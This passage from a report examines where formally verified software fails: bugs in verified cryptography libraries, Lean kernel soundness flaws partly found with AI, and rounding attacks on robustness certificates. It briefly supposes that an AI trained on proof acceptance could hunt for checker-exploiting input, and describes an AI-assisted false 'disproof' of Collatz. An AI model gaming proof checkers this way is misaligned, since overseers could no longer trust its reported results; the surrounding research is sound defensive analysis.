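Researchers quickly found proven repairs for rounding. Interval refining came less than nine months after the first report of the precision-based attack. Libraries took much longer to adopt such repairs, and some never did.

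### Cases that do not fit

Some repairs need no new theorem because they make the program satisfy the premises of the existing one. Examples are correcting a wrong variable in a sensitivity formula and training a model on independently sampled batches instead of shuffled ones. Developers can therefore make the theorem and the program match by changing either one. The failed repairs to floating-point noise did not make them match across the whole calculation, from the random bits to the published number.

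Proven repairs look better in this evidence partly because attackers and researchers have had less occasion to test them. Few libraries adopted snapping, and the inventors of interval refining built it into their own company's software. Desfontaines and Haney worked for that company when they rated its library "not vulnerable". The proof behind interval refining is public for anyone to check, but the software has a much shorter record than the method it replaced.

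## Do machine-checked proofs close the gap?

Researchers wrote most of the proofs behind differential privacy for human readers, and programmers then wrote the code separately. A formal proof leaves less room for mismatches between the two. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that a computer normally does it. When the theorem is about a program, the proof has to account for everything done by the code it covers.

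A machine-checked proof would have prevented some of the leaks in privacy libraries, such as the one caused by IBM's faulty sensitivity formula for linear regression. It would not rule out leaks caused by rounding if it treated the program's numbers as real numbers, or leaks through running time if its specification omitted timing, as the specification for SampCert's noise samplers does. How much these proofs help therefore depends on how often errors remain in the specification, in code that no proof covers, or in the software that checks the proofs. The longest record of how often this happens comes from cryptography.

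### Thirteen flaws in two cryptographic libraries

Cryspen maintains two open-source encryption libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, and has proved parts of libcrux correct in F*, a language for writing programs and proofs together. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine are in code that no proof covers, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in the specifications and proofs themselves.

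One of the nine is a counter in hpke-rs. Each message in an encrypted session needs a *nonce*, a number that must never repeat under the same key, and the library derives it from a count of the messages sent. The count has 32 bits, so after 4,294,967,296 messages it silently returns to zero and the nonces repeat. With one of the supported ciphers, two messages with the same nonce get the same mask, so an eavesdropper can combine them to cancel it, much as the hospital's reader could cancel noise from a reused seed. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* explains that with another cipher, the repetition reveals a key that lets an attacker forge messages. A session sending a thousand messages a second would take about 50 days to repeat a nonce, so few users were ever at risk.

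One of the four is a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard way to agree on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM shrinks whole numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits. The recipient expands each shortened number y again by computing 3,329 · y / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor first and then rounding down, so it should add 2^(d−1). The specification adds 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329 and belongs in the compression formula just above it. With d = 4, it expands 0 to 104 instead of 0, and 1 to 312 instead of 208. (Symbolic Software says that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d it lists. For d = 11 they in fact agree on more than two-thirds of inputs, including 0.)

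The program that people run uses the right constant, so nobody's keys were wrong. But no proof can show that the program meets this specification, and any attempt to complete one would have exposed the mistake. Instead, the build system was set to *admit* the relevant module, which means that F* accepts its claims without checking them. The wrong constant therefore stayed in place from August 2024, when Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, first wrote the file.

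Another of the four is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, all fit in a single bit. A developer added it in a change titled "remove admit", which was supposed to replace unproved assumptions with proofs. The default build also skips proofs in slow modules, including this one, so F* never checked the lemma.

### The reply, and what Symbolic Software disputes

The first version of Kobeissi's work, published on 5 February 2026, reported fewer bugs. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) answered in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a library can use formal verification and still have bugs, but that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code," and invited people to look. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied with three examples: the wrong constant, the false lemma and a missing step in the specification of ML-KEM encryption.

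Whether these three mistakes refute Bhargavan depends on what counts as verified code. All three are in the text that was supposed to establish that the program is right, not in the program that users run.

Two other statements in the reply look weaker. Bhargavan wrote that the repository carefully documents which modules and properties Cryspen has proved. But its status file lists the module with the false lemma as fully verified, while a comment at the top of that module gives its status as "Lax", which means F* has not checked the proofs in full. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen merges it, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that switched on the proofs for slow modules.

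Neither side is neutral. Bhargavan wrote two of the faulty specifications. Symbolic Software sells audits and was angry that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. But Symbolic Software's case rests on quoted lines of public code, and readers can easily check the arithmetic.

The tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F* is also part of the trusted computing base. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five programs that contain security flaws yet compile, pass their tests and go through this translation without a warning. In some of them, the F* version behaves differently from the Rust original, so a proof about the F* version does not carry over to the Rust code. Because these programs were built deliberately, they show that the translation can hide a flaw but not how often it has done so by accident.

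### Nine years of HACL*

HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan also worked on, better shows what verification achieves over time. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which a compiler generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. Firefox and Linux use some of that output. Another 1,800 lines of C, which nobody has verified, connect the generated code to particular platforms.

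Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use, the developers twice found an error in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of connecting code, for instance on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. So a little over 1% of the C code produced most of the bugs. Bhargavan mentions no case of verified code failing to meet its specification.

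That is one developer's account of a project they have ties to, and it doesn't include a total bug count. Still, browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily attacked software, so people would have had many chances to find an ordinary arithmetic error in one of these algorithms.

The proofs depend on some of the same kinds of conditions that failed in differential privacy. Users have to trust F*, the compilers and the system libraries. They also have to deal with timing separately, because an optimizing compiler may make the running time depend on the secret even when cryptographers wrote the code to prevent that. Bhargavan says Cryspen gives no formal guarantee against this for libcrux, and asks anyone worried about side channels to get in touch before using it.

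### 105 million attempts to crash a verified program

lean-zip is a compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, together with its proofs. One of its main theorems says that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that leaves its input unchanged would satisfy that theorem too, so it matters that other proofs cover the compression format itself.

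*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me in April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip using an agent running Anthropic's Claude. The theorems and documentation were removed first, in case the agent gave up on code it knew had been proved correct. The agent used fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours and 105.8 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory error in lean-zip's own code.

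The Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, had an integer overflow bug. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then copies data into those 23 bytes as if they had room for n. A 156-byte ZIP file that misstates its own size is enough to trigger this. The hpke-rs counter and the integer sums in IBM's privacy library failed because of the same kind of overflow.

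The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered. The reader uses the size stated in a file without checking it, so it can try to allocate more memory than the machine has.

The clean result for the rest is partly due to Lean, which prevents most memory errors in any program, proved or not. The fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output. A study of the C compiler CompCert, mentioned on kirancodes.me, better separates the effect of the proofs from that of the language. Random testing found bugs in the part without proofs and none in the verified optimisation passes.

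### When the checker accepts a false proof

A proof assistant such as Lean has a *kernel*, a comparatively small program that checks every step of a proof. False, the statement that is never true, implies every other statement, so someone who can get the kernel to accept a proof of False can get it to accept a proof of anything.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report.

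de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the flaw. Lean users can define their own types of data. When a definition nests one type inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to work with. Parameters that the type's contents never mention vanished from this auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them, and a nonsensical one could slip through. Lean's normal interface does check them. Kumar's proof got around that by handing the definition straight to the kernel. The logic behind Lean was sound, and the program had left out a step.

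Lean had other soundness bugs around the time of the Collatz flaw. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a fix, made three days before Kumar's repository appeared, for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same reference lists three more soundness fixes in *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) on 10 August and another three in *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) on 21 August. Including the Collatz flaw, that makes eight bugs in a month, at least five of them found with AI. In March, people working with AI had already found seven ways to prove False in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Isabelle and many others have had such bugs too.

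None of this means that ordinary Lean proofs are wrong. According to *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, the three flaws from 21 August require deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. That group is growing, and an AI system trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted has a reason to look for such input.

### Two checkers with different bugs

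The usual defence against a faulty checker is to run a second one that other people wrote from scratch. If each checker accepts one in a thousand invalid proofs and their mistakes are independent, both accept only one in a million. This protects against accidental errors, but an adversary who can choose the proof needs to find only one that both checkers accept.

The Collatz proof did get past both Lean's kernel and nanoda, by using a different bug in each. Lean's kernel skipped a parameter that nanoda checked, but an outdated version of nanoda failed to check a type name elsewhere. The proof set that parameter to an expression the outdated version would accept. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before the Lean report, so the current version would have caught the fraud. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the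 report about nanoda.

Separate authors can also make the same mistake. One of the flaws fixed in August was in a test of whether an expression is a logical statement or data. When the test was inconclusive, it returned "data" instead of rejecting the expression. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

Other checkers are less independent than they look. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and so is "not really an independent implementation". lean4lean also had the Collatz bug. It is written in Lean, and its developers eventually want to prove it correct. Their proof had not yet reached the code with the bug, but de Moura writes that it would have exposed the bug there.

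Using a second checker still helps. Of the three flaws fixed on 21 August, nanoda caught the exploits for one and was immune to another because it does not use the Lean runtime. By late November, Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, was running 36 checkers and variants on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, and nine others accepted at least one. A perfect score, like an audit of a privacy library, covers only the flaws people have thought to test for.

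### Flaws that ordinary use would never reach

One of the August bugs shows why these flaws lasted so long. To save time, the kernel cached which expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal too. But Lean's equality test is conservative and sometimes fails to match expressions that are equal, so it can accept the first two pairs and reject the third. The kernel's result for A and C could then depend on which comparisons it had made earlier.

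Even that is harmless in nearly every proof, because the kernel used the shortcut only when two expressions had the same *hash*, a short number computed from their contents. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, an exploit needs constants that make the hashes agree while the kernel works out one part of a definition and disagree while it works out a related part. The two parts then contradict each other, which allows a proof of False. Several official versions of the kernel had the flaw, but nobody would be likely to trigger it by chance.

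Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the flaw with the company's internal models, and an AI agent then built two different exploits for it. A developer could once reasonably treat a flaw this obscure as negligible, but its rarity in everyday use is much weaker evidence of low risk now that searching for flaws takes so little effort. Lean received eight fixes in one month because someone was finally looking hard, not because it had suddenly got worse, since at least some of the bugs were in earlier versions.

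AI has also sped up repairs. On 15 October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four extra kernels and a command that runs them all. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False unless set theory is contradictory. The kernel also checks Lean's main mathematical library with about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

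The official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche's guarantee depends in part on the program it is meant to back up. It also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the fuzzers had found the overflow. The developers therefore translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have exactly the same bug as Lean's.

### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

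Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the theorem means something other than what people think. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) demonstrates this with the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. If the formal statement requires the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0, rather than requiring the sum to equal the target, it is therefore true whenever the sum is too small. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, even though 3 + 3 was the right answer for only one of the 999,998 targets.

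Karazoupis introduced that error deliberately, but Cryspen's developers made theirs by accident. A long specification has many more places for an error than a single line about primes.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down with the Lean version, and finds that the two arguments do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but it does not verify the written argument. Anyone who reads the written argument to learn why the theorem holds is therefore relying on reasoning that no computer has checked.

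Lean's own functions can also differ from the mathematics that describes them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a text. When the function is called to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, its logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original. Lean lets users settle a step in a proof by running compiled code. Trail of Bits proved one answer by logic and the other by running the program, then used the contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and anyone who read Lean's list of the proof's assumptions could have seen that the proof relied on compiled code.

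This same mismatch broke the Laplace mechanism, and Lean's developers have begun to narrow it for rounding. The Lean Language Reference reports that floating-point numbers in Lean have had a logical definition since August 2026, so proofs can account for rounding. The evidence that this definition matches the processor's behavior comes from tests.

### Where the errors were

| Case | In code that no proof covered | In a specification or proof | In the checker or runtime |
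|---|---|---|---|
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| HACL*, 2017–2026 | Most (no total given) | 2 | None reported |
| lean-zip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rocq, March 2026 | – | – | 7 |
| Lean, 22 July to 21 August 2026 | – | – | 8 |

The columns do not show which kind of error is most common, because people searched for different things in each case. It is more informative that none of these errors is in code that had a completed proof, a correct specification and a sound checker. This is nearly true by definition, since such code cannot violate its specification as long as the compiler and the hardware also work. But the record also shows that such code can make up a large part of a system. In HACL*, it makes up almost all the code, including the intricate arithmetic where people keep finding bugs in other cryptographic libraries.

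Nothing comparable exists for differential privacy libraries. A completed proof about their code would have ruled out the uses of wrong variables and the miscalculated sensitivities that Cebere and colleagues found.

Kobeissi objects to what users are told about the proofs. A status file with "yes" next to an unchecked proof misleads them even if every line of the program is correct. Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure there. The two projects differ in how they document the gaps, whether they run their proofs automatically and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover, and better theorems would not fix problems in any of these areas.

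For mathematics, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code from an AI carries real information once it has been put through certain tests. It rejects both the view that Lean code makes a paper certainly correct and the view that soundness bugs make the check nearly worthless. OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and later retracted three that had none. This is only weak evidence for Lean, because the three retractions stemmed from the same sign error and so are not independent. As of November, nobody had systematically run the tests Xena recommends on those papers.

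## Do robustness certificates for neural networks fail in the same way?

A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network put an image in a different class. An image altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*. A *robustness certificate* is a proved statement that no adversarial example exists within a distance r of an image x:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, then the network gives x′ the same class as x.

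Like differential privacy, a robustness certificate limits how much an output can change when the input changes slightly, and the usual proofs of both assume exact arithmetic. Rounding has produced false certificates, just as it has produced privacy leaks. But for ordinary networks, and for the sizes of input change people care about, false certificates are much harder to find than privacy leaks.

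### A certificate from one multiplication

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its *margin* over a rival class is the winner's score minus the rival's. Suppose that moving the image by a distance d changes this margin by at most L · d, where L is a fixed number called a *Lipschitz constant*. Then for every x′ within r of x,

margin at x′ ≥ margin at x − L · r.

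If the margin at x is greater than L · r for every rival class, no rival can overtake the winner within that distance, and the certifier can issue a certificate. (Papers on certificates usually write ε for the distance. Here r keeps it apart from the privacy loss.)

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 7.0 for "3" and 4.6 for "8", the only other class, and L is 6. The margin is 2.4. Within a distance of 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.8, so at least 0.6 remains and the certifier certifies the image. Within a distance of 0.5, the margin might fall by 3, so the certifier does not certify it. The image could still be robust at that distance, because L describes the worst case over all images.

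L is calculated from the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds fixed numbers called *biases* and typically replaces negative results with zero. Only the matrix can push two inputs further apart. If the first layer stretches distances by at most 2, and the second changes the margin by at most 3 times the distance between its inputs, then L is 6. L plays the same role as sensitivity in the Laplace mechanism, and too small a value for either makes its guarantee false.

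### Certificates made from private noise

Some certificates come directly from the theory of differential privacy. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2018) introduced the idea. It treats two nearby images like neighbouring datasets and adds a layer of random noise to the network so that the scores satisfy the privacy inequality.

Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the privacy loss is ε. Moving from one image to the other can lower the winner's average score by a factor of at most e^ε and raise a rival's by at most the same factor. The winner therefore stays ahead if its average is more than e^(2ε) times every rival's. At ε = 0.5, e^(2ε) is about 2.7, so an average of 0.8 for the winner and 0.2 for its closest rival is enough for a certificate. The method also allows the looser definition with δ, which requires a somewhat larger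 lead. The program estimates the averages by running the network many times with fresh noise, and more runs make a wrong certificate less likely.

This work led to *randomized smoothing*, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least p, where p is more than one half, a theorem guarantees that it stays the most common for every image closer than

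r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 1.16.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the common answer from the rest. Moving the image by r towards that boundary lowers the answer's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than the certified distance. The theorem makes no other assumption about the classifier, so it applies to networks far too large for most other methods. It must also hold for a classifier designed to break it.

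### A classifier that depends on the last digits

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built such a classifier. Its input is a single number x, the brightness of one pixel after adding noise. It answers 1 if

(x − a) + a = x,

with a = 210/255, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the answer is always 1.

The three-digit computer from the rounding example shows what happens on a real machine. Suppose a is 1 and x is 0.0843, which only a count of 0 could produce. Subtracting 1 gives −0.9157, which rounds to −0.916, and adding 1 back gives 0.084. This differs from x, so the classifier outputs 0. The formula therefore tests whether x could be a noisy version of a, just as the precision-based attack on privacy libraries tests a published count.

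With 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, the classifier returned 1 essentially every time for a pixel of brightness 210/255. Under the smoothing theorem, this certified that the smoothed output would stay 1 within a distance of 1.26. A black pixel is 0.82 away, but the classifier returned 1 for it 46% of the time. The smoothed output there was therefore 0, which made the certificate false.

Each colour value in an image gives another chance to tell it apart from an altered copy. Voráček and Hein calculated that when σ is 1 and a colour value is at least 5/255, changing it by no more than 2/255 can ensure that fewer than 99% of its noisy versions could also have come from the new value. A small colour photograph has 3,072 colour values. If half of them are bright enough and are changed in this way, the probability that a noisy copy of the photograph could also have come from the altered one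 is below 0.99^1536, or about one in five million. The theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of the two photographs, but on a real computer they barely overlap.

Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier that gets certificates at a distance of 3 for each of 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, even though each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use this classifier on a known test set and an ordinary network on everything else. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers programmed engines to recognise an emissions test.

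The theorem also assumes that the classifier's output does not depend on earlier inputs. A classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards can receive a false certificate even without any rounding, much as a variable shared between records broke the sensitivity bound in PINQ.

Voráček and Hein also give a version of smoothing that is sound in floating-point arithmetic and assumes only a source of fair coin tosses. For ordinary images, whose pixels take 256 possible values, it takes almost no extra time. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the old ones, so they found no sign that rounding had accidentally produced misleading certificates.

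### Attacks that leave the network alone

Other tools, called *verifiers*, analyse the network's weights directly. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier either proves that an image is robust or produces an adversarial example. Its analysis has no margin to absorb errors, so an attacker can look for an image that barely passes.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack networks verified with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until the verifier could barely prove it robust, and used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to changing class. They then made random changes of up to two ten-millionths to that nearby image's pixels, running the network after each one, until rounding errors made the network assign the image to another class.

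The attack was tested on 32 handwritten digits from the MNIST test set and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, each with five ways of running the same network in the PyTorch library. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Against a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, it succeeded in 32 of 64 cases, compared with 8 to 18 for each of the other four methods. A certificate for "the network" therefore doesn't specify which program it covers.

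CROWN, an *incomplete* verifier that overestimates how much the scores can change, gave no false certificates for the same images. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could get a false certificate from it only by designing the network's structure and weights themselves.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, attacked the calculation of the certified distance. A linear classifier decides between two classes by the sign of w · x + b, and the exact distance from x to its decision boundary is

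R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

If rounding makes the computed R slightly too large, the certificate covers a thin strip beyond the boundary. The attack moves x straight towards the boundary, as far as the certificate allows, then tries neighbouring floating-point values until one lands in the strip.

The attack by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found adversarial examples for more than 50% of random linear classifiers and for up to 15% of the images tested on a neural network. An example counted as a success if its distance from the original input, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, was within the certified radius. Because that arithmetic can round the distance down, they also tested with a guaranteed upper bound on the distance, and the success rates fell but stayed above zero.

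For a linear classifier, such a false certificate is often harmless, because an attacker who can change an image by R can usually also change it by R plus a ten-trillionth, which a correct certificate would not rule out. In a privacy attack, by contrast, a rounding error in the last digit can reveal a patient's whole diagnosis. But the errors in robustness certificates ranged from about 10^(−13) to 10^3, depending on the model and the data, and some attacks still worked after the researchers had subtracted 0.1 from the certified distance. They recommend *interval arithmetic*, which computes a lower and an upper bound at every step and rounds them outwards, so that the computed distance is never too large.

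### The network that actually runs

Careful arithmetic in the verifier is not enough if the verifier analyses a different network from the one in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes *theoretical soundness* (correctly bounding the outputs of the real-number network) from *practical soundness* (correctly bounding the outputs of the deployed program).

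Exact and floating-point arithmetic can give different results even for a sum of three numbers. In exact arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24 and the result is 0. In the 64-bit format, the result is 1.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is 1, but 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 0. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and the first order gets an interval containing only 1. That interval is correct for the real-number network, but a program that uses the second order produces 0, which is outside it. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same image.

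An attacker can use such a sum to hide a trigger in a network. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their classifications when the program uses a particular precision or order of addition. The machine and its software trigger the change, so the attacker does not need an unusual image. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still use rounded arithmetic, which the proof would not cover.

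### False certificates from a verified certifier

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on a certifier that Tobler's team had formally verified. The certifier uses the Lipschitz check from the start of this section and calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. But the proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic, and the networks in Murray's tests ran in 32-bit floating point.

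Lipschitz certifiers are conservative, because L overestimates how much the margin can change near most images, but this does not always outweigh the rounding. Murray searched for images very close to a decision boundary and collected 30 false certificates for each of three networks, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The certified distances were only between about 4 × 10^(−8) and 2 × 10^(−6), far too small to matter in practice.

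Murray then looked for false certificates at the distances researchers normally use for these networks: 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. In a digit image of 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.3 lets one pixel change by 0.3 or every pixel by about 0.011. For each certified test image, Murray searched within the distance being tested for another ordinary image that the network classified differently, and found none for any of the three networks.

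In the example with scores of 7.0 and 4.6, the check passed with 0.6 to spare. If rounding moves each computed margin by a millionth, that slack is 300,000 times what is needed to keep the certificate valid. Slack this large explains why false certificates are hard to find, although an incomplete search cannot rule them all out.

Someone who chooses the weights can remove this protection. Murray added a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and changed the output layer's biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the scores almost unchanged. It does not change L, because biases shift all images equally. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so when the output layer cancels the added million, the remaining scores contain large rounding errors.

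The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and the search found false certificates for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5% of that network's certificates) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The search may have missed some, so these counts are minimums. The formal proof was correct, but one of its premises was false.

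### Allowing for rounding in the check

Replacing L with a larger number would not repair the check. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two images that are almost identical, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps L for the real-number network and calculates separately how far the floating-point network can depart from it. Let E₁ be the largest possible difference between the computed and the exact margin at x, and E₂ the largest such difference anywhere within r of x. Then

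computed margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x′ − E₂

≥ exact margin at x − L · r − E₂

≥ computed margin at x − E₁ − L · r − E₂.

The new check issues a certificate only if the last line is positive for every rival class. In the earlier example, rounding bounds of 0.01 each would leave 0.58, so the certifier would still issue a certificate. With bounds of 0.4 each, it would not.

The program calculates these bounds one layer at a time. At each layer, it multiplies the error from the previous layer by slightly more than the largest factor by which the layer's matrix can stretch a distance, then adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of the numbers in that layer. Adding a million to the biases therefore makes the bounds much larger, even though L stays the same. The program also checks that no number can overflow. It rejected all the false certificates Murray had found, and it certified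 nothing on the altered networks at the standard distances.

The new check also rejects some inputs that the old one accepted, as the table shows for six networks. The HIGGS network classifies particle collisions, and the two EMNIST networks classify handwritten characters. The last column uses extra measurements, taken by running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, to bound the rounding error more tightly.

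| Network | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | Certified, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

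CIFAR-10 loses the most because its photographs contain many large pixel values, which increase the rounding bounds, and the certified distance is small, which makes L · r small. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture but loses only about one percentage point.

A certified answer can also be wrong. Of the CIFAR-10 test images, 46.12% passed the original check, but only 35.95% both passed it and were classified correctly.

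Numerical precision matters more than the choice of network. Allowing for rounding loses no certificates if the networks run in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing. ERAN, the only other public verifier that Murray knew of for floating-point networks of this size, also certifies nothing at 16 bits. In its standard 32-bit setting, it certifies almost nothing on four of the five image networks.

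Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its exact-arithmetic part reproduced the verified certifier's results on three networks, which is good evidence that this part is correct, but a mistake in the new rounding code could still produce a false certificate. Generative AI helped develop both the proofs and the program, and Murray reviewed the definitions, axioms and main theorems.

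The theorem also depends on assumptions about how the network runs. The written version of the rounding bound holds for any order of addition, which would cover one of the tricks that Szász and colleagues used, but the Rocq version holds for only one fixed order. Both versions assume that the processor rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can represent. Murray ran the networks in a simple program that rounds this way, and avoided the TensorFlow library because it replaces some very small 32-bit numbers with zero. Many graphics processors also merge several operations into one, which the theory does not yet cover.

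### How competitions test verifiers

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on shared problems. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports that the network is unsafe has to supply an input that violates the property. A false claim of safety can go unnoticed if no other tool finds such an input.

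The organisers also include problems with known answers. One set in the 2025 competition contained only networks with counterexamples that are hard to find by ordinary search, so any claim of safety indicated a bug. Another set translates 100 logic puzzles into neural networks, half with a solution and half without.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an input that broke the rule being checked on a competitor's machine might not break it on the organisers'. They therefore scored the competition twice, first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples rose from 62 to 495. Most came from SobolBox, which can call a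 network safe after sampling its outputs, and sampling does not prove safety. But the number also rose for tools that try to give proofs.

A numerical tolerance can make a correct proof look wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that an output never exceeds 1, and another tool finds an input with an output of 0.9999999. If the tolerance is loose enough to count that input as a violation, the organisers penalise the verifier for a correct result.

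*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules meant to prevent this. The organisers run every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. These rules make the results repeatable, but they don't establish what a borderline network would do on other machines.

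Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had none.

The organisers' long-term goal is to require every claim of safety to come with a proof that a separate program could check. This would catch many bugs in the verifiers. But a proof about a network with exact arithmetic would still not guarantee that the result holds for the deployed network.

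### Why rounding does less damage here

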